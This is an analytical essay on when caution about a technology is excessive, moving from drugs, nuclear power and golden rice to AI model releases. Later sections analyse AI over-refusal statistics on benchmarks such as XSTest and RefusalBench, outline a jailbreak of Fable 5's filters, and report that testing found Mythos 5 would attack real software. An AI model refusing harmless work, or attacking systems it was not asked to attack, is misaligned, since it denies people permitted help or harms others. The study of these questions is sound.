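Suppose an AI model that sets drug doses would save 1,000 lives if it works and cause 9,000 deaths if it has a hidden flaw. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the expected gain is 950 lives and the expected loss is 450, so hospitals should use it. If the chance is 20%, the expected gain is 800 and the expected loss is 1,800, so they shouldn't. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of a flaw is B / (B + H), where B is the number of lives saved if the model works and H is the number lost if it is flawed. That chance is 10% here, and it would be 1% if the harm were 99 times the benefit.

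Good decisions can still turn out badly. If hospitals rightly adopt 20 such models, each with a 5% chance of a flaw, they should still expect about one disaster. The outcome alone therefore doesn't prove that people were reckless or timid.

Caution is excessive when people get the rule's inputs wrong in a way that favours blocking. They may ignore the benefit (treating B as zero), assume a higher p than the evidence supports, or fail to lower p when new evidence warrants it. Recklessness comes from the same mistakes in the other direction, such as ignoring H because the harm would fall on somebody else.

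### Harm that can't be undone, and the value of waiting

People can often wait and learn more before deciding, but the simple rule assumes they must make a final decision now. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the dosing model is safe and would save 1,000 lives a year for ten years, and a 20% chance that it would kill 20,000 people. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 20,000 = 4,000 lives, so the simple rule favours release. But if a one-year study would show for certain whether the model is safe, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 9,000 = 7,200 lives, because the hospitals would lose a year of benefit but avoid releasing a harmful model.

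Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something soon enough, which with these numbers means the study can take no more than five years. If the hospitals wait a year and learn nothing, they face the same gamble but can expect to save 800 fewer lives.

It also matters whether the harm is reversible. If doctors would notice the flaw after 1,000 deaths and switch the model off, releasing it now would be worth 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 7,800 lives, better than waiting for the study. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this extra value of keeping a choice open. A pause on AI is much easier to defend if it comes with research that could change the decision, and if nobody could stop the feared harm once it began.

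### What the precautionary principle asks for

The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, as quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024), "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Governments can still weigh the benefits, and the words "cost-effective" more or less require them to.

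The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. Until they show that it is safe, nobody may use it. The decision does not depend on how likely the harm is or what people lose by going without the technology.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A nuclear reactor might melt down, so the principle forbids running it. But if the reactor closes, power stations may burn more coal, and the smoke may kill people, so the principle also forbids closing it. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they see only some of the risks, usually the new or vivid ones. In practice, they therefore apply the principle only to the risks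 they already fear.

A similar objection borrows from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to worship God. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, quote Henk van den Belt's reply that nobody can rule out a jealous Odin who punishes people for worshipping God. If a mere possibility is enough to justify a conclusion, it can also justify the opposite one. Likewise, nobody can rule out that advanced AI will wipe out humanity, or that humanity will die in a pandemic that advanced AI would have stopped.

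A defender of precaution can answer that these two possibilities aren't equally likely, because humanity has survived many pandemics without AI but has no experience of machines more capable than itself. This is reasonable, but it depends on comparing probabilities, which the strong version of the precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a better defence of worst-case reasoning in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argues that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when three conditions, taken from John Rawls, hold: they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. He adds that the feared outcome must be realistic, which excludes fears about Odin.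 A mountaineer who could save ten minutes by crossing an untested snow bridge meets all three conditions and should take the long way round.

Advanced AI meets the first condition fairly well, because AI researchers' estimates of the extinction risk vary widely. It also meets the third, if extinction is a realistic outcome. It meets the second less well, because people care a great deal about curing disease.

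In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning fails when the possible loss is total ruin, because nobody would be left to benefit from later gains. If the risk of ruin is p each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 1% annual risk leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century. They apply this argument to genetically modified crops, which they think could do harm that spreads through whole ecosystems, but mostly not to nuclear power, whose accidents stay in one region.

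Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale since 1996 without any such ruin. If the annual risk were 10%, the chance of avoiding ruin for thirty years would be only about 4%, so this record is strong evidence against a risk that high. But it is almost no evidence against an annual risk of 0.1%, because the chance would then be 97%. The ruin argument is therefore hard to refute from experience, whether people apply it to crops or to AI. Even Sunstein accepts a narrow form of worst-case reasoning for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also count what they would give up to avoid them.

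### Thalidomide, and why regulators prefer false alarms

Regulators of medicines have had to choose between these two errors for decades, and their best-known success was refusing to approve thalidomide in the United States. Merrell applied to sell the drug there in September 1960. West Germans had been able to buy it as a sedative since 1957, and women also took it for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a month before the application, thought the safety data were poor and sent it back. She then read a report of nerve damage in British patients and asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which the company couldn't do.

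In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, some from samples that Merrell had given to doctors before approval.

Kelsey's caution was not excessive by any of the three tests. The benefit was small because other sedatives existed, she had specific evidence of harm, and Merrell could have changed her mind with better data. She didn't know about the birth defects when she first refused, so she was lucky to prevent as much harm as she did, but her refusal was justified even without that knowledge. The refusal also wasn't permanent. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict rules to prevent its use in pregnancy.

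People harmed by a bad drug are easier to identify than the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died because a good drug came late. Newspapers could print photographs of the children thalidomide had harmed, for example. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too many to count.

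This lowers the turning point. In the first example, where a flawed model does nine times as much harm as a safe one prevents, officials should block it above a 10% chance of harm. If they get the full blame for deaths they allow but only a tenth of the blame for deaths they fail to prevent, their turning point falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 9), or about 1%. They would then block many things that the rule favours allowing, even if they were not personally fearful.

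Deaths caused by delays in drug approval are harder to count. In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a heart drug known as a beta blocker, for survivors of heart attacks, and estimated that it could save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Critics concluded that each year of earlier delay had caused that many deaths. But the large Norwegian trial that settled the question had been published only that April. Much of the delay therefore came from waiting for evidence, not from the FDA ignoring it.

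Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) came closest to applying the decision rule to the FDA, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* For different diseases, they weighed the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work against the harm of rejecting one that does. Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of the first error. By their estimates, the best threshold was 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly. On these figures, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others.

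People who lose from false alarms can sometimes draw attention to their losses. AIDS patients knew that delays in drug approval affected them, and in 1988 they surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Faster approval followed. But regulators have also continued to miss dangers. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale from 1999 to 2004, and FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

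A drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell a drug, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model. They earn money from a release and bear only part of any harm, so they have more incentive to overlook a danger than to raise a false alarm. The opposite bias, toward false alarms, would become a serious problem for AI if governments gave an agency like the FDA the power to approve models.

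### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany took eight of its 17 reactors offline almost immediately. Around 250,000 people protested against nuclear power, and by May the government had decided to close those eight permanently and phase out the rest. The accident revealed little about German reactors, which do not face tsunamis of that kind.

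Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how closing ten reactors between 2011 and 2017 affected health. They could not observe how much electricity each power station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open, so they trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and the plants to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. In these predictions, the closures reduced nuclear output by 53.2 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3.

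They estimated from plants' reported emissions that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. As a check, they used pollution monitors near the plants and counted only people living within 20 kilometres. That gave roughly 540 deaths a year, about half as many. Both methods find an effect, but its size is uncertain.

Jarvis and colleagues' working paper put the total cost at $12 billion a year, mostly from these deaths. They lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the journal version. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

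A rough calculation supports them. The working paper cites estimates of $330–750 billion for the cost of the Fukushima accident. If an accident in Germany cost €700 billion, near the top of that range, closing the ten reactors would be worth €3–8 billion a year only if they would otherwise have had an accident every 90 to 230 years. The world's reactors have together run for roughly 20,000 years and had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every thousand years. The closures therefore cost at least four times what they were worth, leaving aside the smaller cost of storing waste.

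Fear of another Fukushima wasn't the only reason for the closures. Around 2000, an earlier government had agreed to end nuclear power by 2022. The government of 2011 had given the newest reactors extra years, but then returned to roughly the earlier plan. The deaths also depended on what replaced the reactors, since Germany could have closed coal plants first. Even so, *Out of phase*, a summary from the research group emLab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that the effects lasted through 2019 after allowing for the faster growth of renewable energy.

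Japan's reactors also went offline after the accident, and power companies replaced them with imported fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions, but much less in those that had relied less on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these differences to estimate how much less electricity people used when it cost more, and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities.

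Those cities held 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if people elsewhere reacted the same way. By comparison, the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident and more than 2,000 to the strain of the evacuation and its aftermath. The estimate of deaths from the cold is less direct than the German one because it infers electricity use from price and then deaths from electricity use, and an error in either step would change the result. Japan also had a better reason to stop its reactors than Germany did, at least until engineers had checked them for earthquakes and tsunamis.

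Both countries show that people can give up a useful technology after a frightening accident and lose more lives than they save. AI partly resembles nuclear power, since the feared event is rare and dramatic and nobody can identify the people harmed by caution. But thousands of reactor-years allow a fair estimate of the chance of a meltdown, and nobody has similar data for an AI catastrophe. Even the worst nuclear accident is regional, while an AI catastrophe might not be. And closing reactors caused deaths within months because coal replaced them, whereas slowing frontier AI would mostly leave people with the medicine they already have.

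### Golden rice

Golden rice contains added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its developers meant it for poor children who eat little besides rice. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype in 1999, but fifteen years later no country had approved it for farming.

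Wesseler and Zilberman calculated how many healthy life years India lost to the delay. They started from an earlier estimate, based on pessimistic assumptions, that the benefit would be about 204,000 healthy life years a year. Over the ten years from 2002, when breeders had expected the first varieties, this comes to about 2 million. Discounting later years by 3% a year reduces the loss to 1.4 million, the figure people usually quote.

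They also asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. In their model, the government can introduce the rice now and bear the feared cost G, or wait until it learns whether the fear was justified. Going ahead now is better if

G < N × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h).

N is the net benefit excluding the feared cost, μ is the discount rate, q is the probability that the fear proves unfounded, and 1/h is the average number of years until the answer is known. With a discount rate of 3%, a 50% chance that the fear is unfounded and an average wait of ten years, the fraction is 0.61. N was about $2.76 billion, so the government must have feared at least $1.7 billion of irreversible harm.

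The length of the wait for an answer matters here for the same reason as in the hospital example. If the answer takes two years, a feared cost equal to 53% of the benefit justifies waiting. If it takes a century, the feared cost has to reach 87%. Wesseler and Zilberman point out that opponents therefore gain most from raising a new worry shortly before a decision, when an answer seems close and waiting seems to sacrifice little.

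Wesseler and Zilberman call the $1.7 billion the economic power of the opposition, but they infer it from the delay itself. In their model, a delay with some other cause also counts as opposition, so the figure is not a measurement of anyone's fear.

Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, think golden rice was late because it had not done well in test plots in the Philippines. In 2016 they found little evidence that activists were to blame (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016). They call the idea that the rice was ready in 2002 "silly" in Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), and note that in 2017 the institute developing it still had to breed it into suitable Asian varieties. They also found that many families with children short of vitamin A have no land to plant it on. Meanwhile, the Philippines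 halved childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that regulation was one reason the breeding was slow. Regulators approve each insertion of the genes separately, so breeders had to choose one and cross it into local varieties instead of trying many in parallel. They add that they chose India because vitamin A deficiency is likely to last there, and agree that golden rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives existed everywhere. This answers part of the criticism, but the size of the loss still depends on when the rice would have been ready under lighter rules, which nobody knows. If it would have been ready in 2007, about half of the loss disappears, and if in 2012, all of it does.

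The Philippine government issued a permit for commercial growing in July 2021, and the Court of Appeals revoked it in April 2024, as PhilRice (2024), the national rice institute, acknowledged. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about environmental effects. The ban was still in force in December 2025, while the Supreme Court reviewed it.

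The court relied on the Rio Declaration, which rejects uncertainty as an excuse for failing to protect the environment, but reversed its meaning by treating uncertainty as enough to stop the rice. No experiment can provide full certainty, so no evidence could satisfy this standard. Such caution fails the third test whatever the true risk is. It is also selective, since Filipino farmers grow genetically engineered corn on 741,000 hectares. The number of children affected is probably much smaller than in India, given how far the deficiency had already fallen.

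Golden rice resembles a narrow medical AI system more than a frontier model, because it does one thing and people can test whether it works. Some opponents objected less to the rice itself than to the more profitable engineered crops that might follow, and called it a Trojan horse for them. Regulators could make the same kind of mistake with AI if they applied the same rules to a program that reads mammograms and a general model that writes software. The history of golden rice provides little evidence about whether the general model is safe.

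### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Researchers had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Berg's group worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or new genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape and infect people. They had no evidence that this would happen and no good way to estimate how likely it was.

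Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, the conference centre where AI researchers agreed on their principles in 2017. They decided that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, including the use of bacterial strains that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned this decision into detailed guidelines in 1976. Its scientists then tested one of the fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less dangerous than the virus, and the institutes relaxed the rules.

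The feared epidemic never came, so in hindsight the pause was a false alarm. It still wasn't excessive. Berg's group could not estimate p, the possible harm was large and might have been irreversible, and postponing some experiments for about seven months cost little. People also used the time to design precautions and changed the rules when the evidence came in. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, and the FDA approved it for patients in 1982. Diabetics had insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime. (James Watson, who signed the letter, later regretted it and thought the danger had been exaggerated from the start.)

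In some ways this is the closest precedent for AI. Leading researchers in the field raised the alarm about a general technique, and they wanted to continue once it was safer. But few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and no company was yet earning billions from the technique. The scientists could also grow a weakened form of the dangerous organism and test it on mice. Nobody can yet run a test like that on a superhuman AI. The episode shows that research can resume after a short, narrow pause, but one case doesn't settle whether AI research would.

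### What the 2026 polls measure

Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compares five surveys and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them. A September Quinnipiac poll it cites found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

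These poll answers can't show whether the fear is excessive, because they leave out most of the information needed to apply the decision rule. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both be "very concerned". Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of extinction, a lost job or a higher electricity bill, and the answer doesn't show how much medical progress they would give up for a slower pace. A more useful poll would ask for the probability of extinction, describe a benefit of AI and ask how long the person would be willing to wait for it.

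*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, also found regional differences, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. An AI system that threatened human survival would threaten all of these regions, so people's nervousness must depend partly on something other than that danger. Differences in jobs or trust in government could explain some of the variation.

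Past polls are no better a guide to danger. In 2015, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out, although the pollution that followed was killing hundreds of people a year. In 1961, while Kelsey was delaying approval of thalidomide, hardly any Americans had heard of the drug, so a poll would have found almost no fear of it.

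## AI models withheld, withdrawn or trained to refuse

Developers and one government have withheld, switched off or restricted working AI models out of caution. The losses are easier to judge than those from a delayed cancer cure, because people lost the use of something that already existed.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story or a piece of fiction coherently for about a page. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, but OpenAI published only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI had no cases of misuse to cite, since nobody outside the company had the model. Its evidence was the quality of the samples, including a fluent report about unicorns living in the Andes.

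Many researchers were annoyed. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating a modest advance for publicity, and academics complained that they couldn't check its claims or study the model's flaws. Hugh Zhang, in an open letter in the online magazine The Gradient, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which did little lasting damage because everyone knows that people can fake photographs.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model, using computing time they valued at about $50,000. At the full release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but hadn't found them doing it. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full model scored 6.91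 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, so the last few months of delay had held back a model whose text was only slightly more credible.

People now often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. It didn't produce the feared flood of fake news, but the clean record OpenAI reported in November was weak evidence about the full model, since most people had only had access to smaller versions. Propagandists did later use stronger models. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and that none of the campaigns had gained much of an audience.

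The delay also did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for a model with few practical uses, and learned something about detecting machine-written text in the meantime. It's hard to call that a serious mistake, whether of too much caution or too little. A better criticism is that withholding the model could only keep it from others for a few months, because two graduates with a modest budget could rebuild it.

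### Claude Mythos and the chosen defenders

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model could find unknown security holes in software that experts had examined for decades, and could chain several into a working attack without help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms whose systems support critical infrastructure, and then to about 40 more software companies. The firms were to find and fix the holes in their own software before attackers did.

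OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 from nearly everyone, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos to the people who could do the most good with it. Much of the benefit reached people who never used the model, since anyone who updates a repaired program is safer. Organisations left off the list lost out, including foreign governments and companies that wanted Mythos to secure their own code. A hospital got nothing from the arrangement if none of the chosen firms maintained its software.

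The list was also hard to keep short. According to Herrera and Nolan, the US government approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic.

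A head start for defenders lasts only until attackers have a similar model. By the end of June, China was getting closer to a competing model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). So withholding Mythos was useful to the extent that its users repaired software faster than rivals caught up. Nobody has published figures showing whether they did.

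### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone else on 9 June 2026. It was the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, with filters meant to block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Three days later, neither model was available.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around the filters (a jailbreak). Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, in a call about something else. The next day, officials told Anthropic that it had 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic didn't, and that evening the Commerce Department prohibited it from giving any foreign national access to them without permission. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)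 explains that the company couldn't check anyone's nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for all its customers.

The government cited national security as its reason. It feared that hostile users would bypass the safeguards on the model's hacking ability. Officials also thought Anthropic had been overconfident and dismissed the report instead of fixing the problem or pausing access, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

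Anthropic replied that the government's response was out of proportion. It said the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that if this justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, agreed that the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what defenders ordinarily ask.

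Anthropic later tested its argument on one case from Amazon's report, in which Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a security hole. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight weaker models that could all produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was testing its own product, but the test is specific enough for others to repeat.

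The government had a reasonable argument. On a Friday afternoon, officials couldn't know whether the same trick would unlock worse things than Amazon had found, and a short suspension is reversible, while a large cyberattack may not be. But they reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build, according to Herrera and Nolan. This resembles the Philippine court's demand for full certainty about golden rice. If officials had held to that demand, no evidence could have brought Fable 5 back.

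On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

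### What the withdrawal cost

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The order excluded its Canadian developers, who work in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that it had a contractual right to Fable 5 and that the order went beyond export-control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Charlie Bullock, an AI law researcher, had told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress never designed export-control powers for AI models that people use online.

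The legal argument looks stronger than the claim about harm. Fable 5 was three days old when it became unavailable, so few companies can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A fair measure of the loss is the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model over less than three weeks. Nobody has published an estimate of that loss, and the public evidence is little more precise than Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which describes the blackout as "deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters.

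The order set back safety work by cutting off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating both models. A month after access returned, the institute's testing revealed that Mythos 5 would attack real people's software. A longer ban might have delayed that discovery. Officials had issued the order because they were worried about what people would do with the model, not about what it would do on its own.

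The order probably had a larger effect on later releases. The US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market, and one person familiar with the order described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Within two weeks, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started work on a common scale for jailbreaks, which might prevent a repeat. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A government could then at least say in advance what score would justify a recall.

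The suspension was temporary, but the new filter remained in place. Anthropic says it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. This slightly disrupts the affected users' work every day, and few of them will sue over it.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal happens when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, but a model may refuse because of the word "kill".

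Safety training is one reason models refuse harmless requests. People or grading models mark down harmful answers, and refusing reliably avoids the penalty. If alarming words appear in many dangerous training requests but few innocent ones, a model can fit the examples well by refusing whenever those words appear, which is a simpler rule than its developers intended.

The other cause is a filter, or classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks some of them. It can block a request that the main model would have answered. Developers deliberately make these filters too strict, blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this extra strictness a "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and admitted at the launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would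 be ideal".

### From XSTest to RefusalBench

Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, the first test made specifically for over-refusal, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including the one about the Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright.

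A year later, OR-Bench expanded the method to 80,000 prompts. It used a language model to write harmful requests and rewrite them into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and other models to discard any that were still harmful. Among the 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Many developers of that period were apparently reducing one kind of error by accepting more of the other, rather than making their models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

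XSTest is now too easy to be much use to developers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 six models refused only 0.4–2.8% of XSTest prompts but 15.2–45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set. It also reports that on the hard part of OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused 6.2%. Some prompts in the harder sets may not be entirely harmless, so even a perfect model might refuse some of them.

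General tests can also miss refusals that affect specialists. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 prompts about designing proteins, in groups of three that differed only in the target. The first prompt in a group might ask for a protein that binds to EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs already target, the second for one that binds to a tuberculosis protein, and the third for one that binds to a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. They ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models.

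Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. On a smaller set of 12 harmless prompts, again with five tries each, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7%. Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same form, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that they came from a filter in front of the models rather than from the models themselves.

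A high refusal rate didn't mean good judgment. To measure that, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of risky prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though it was only seventh in overall refusals. Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at catching the risky prompts, so its extra refusals bought nothing that this test could detect. (The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and most of their "risky" prompts could come from scientists making antidotes or vaccines.)

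Refusals do more damage when an agent is running a long experiment. If the agent has to predict a protein's shape, design a binding partner for it and simulate the two together, a refusal at one step prevents all the later ones. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of agents on protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task.

### Biologists and Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A person who asked it to explain a blood test got an answer from a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests suggested the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that the only alternative to a crude filter was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The filter let Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner to people in other fields, such as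 programmers and lawyers.

In August a retrained filter cut these diversions by about 85%, which helped doctors and students most. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it can't be used for professional biology or drug development. Yet Anthropic says AI could do the most good in biology and medicine. Of the cases of over-caution so far, this one comes closest to the old fear that worry about AI would hold back medicine. However, biologists still have a strong model in Opus 5, and the gap between the two models may be small for many tasks.

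The danger is real, but it is hard to separate from the benefit. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from the part of a snake's venom that makes blood pressure crash. Either a pharmacologist or a poisoner could ask how to isolate that component. In September Anthropic reported blocking several scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), quoting The New York Times, adds that the company couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. Some of the blocked work may therefore have been dangerous and some harmless.

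### A filter looking for rare misuse

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent people when misuse is rare. Suppose a model receives a million biology requests, of which 100 come from people who mean harm. A narrow filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. A wide filter catches 99% but wrongly blocks 10%.

| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
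| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 90 | 10 | 9,999 |
| Wide | 99 | 1 | 99,990 |
| Wide, then retrained | 99 | 1 | about 15,000 |

More than 99% of the people the narrow filter blocks have done nothing wrong. The wide filter stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 90,000 more legitimate ones, or about 10,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. If each blocked user loses ten minutes, those 10,000 blocked requests add up to about 1,700 hours, close to a year of one person's work.

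Whether that is too much depends on what the filter stops, so the same filter can be too strict for one subject and too lax for another. A year of work is a lot to lose to prevent one phishing email. But if each harmful request had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people, stopping one would save ten lives on average, and most people would accept that loss of work.

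These figures make the filter look more effective than it is, because someone Fable 5 turns away can try another model. If weaker models give the same answer, as they did with Amazon's security holes, blocking it denies legitimate users help while protecting hardly anyone.

The last row of the table applies an 85% cut in wrongful blocks, like the one Anthropic reported, and assumes that the filter catches as much misuse as before. Anthropic says only that its new filter still generally catches harmful and risky research. If the assumption is roughly right, retraining the filter did far more good than loosening it would have, because switching from the wide filter to the narrow one would let nine more harmful requests through.

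### Ways to refuse less

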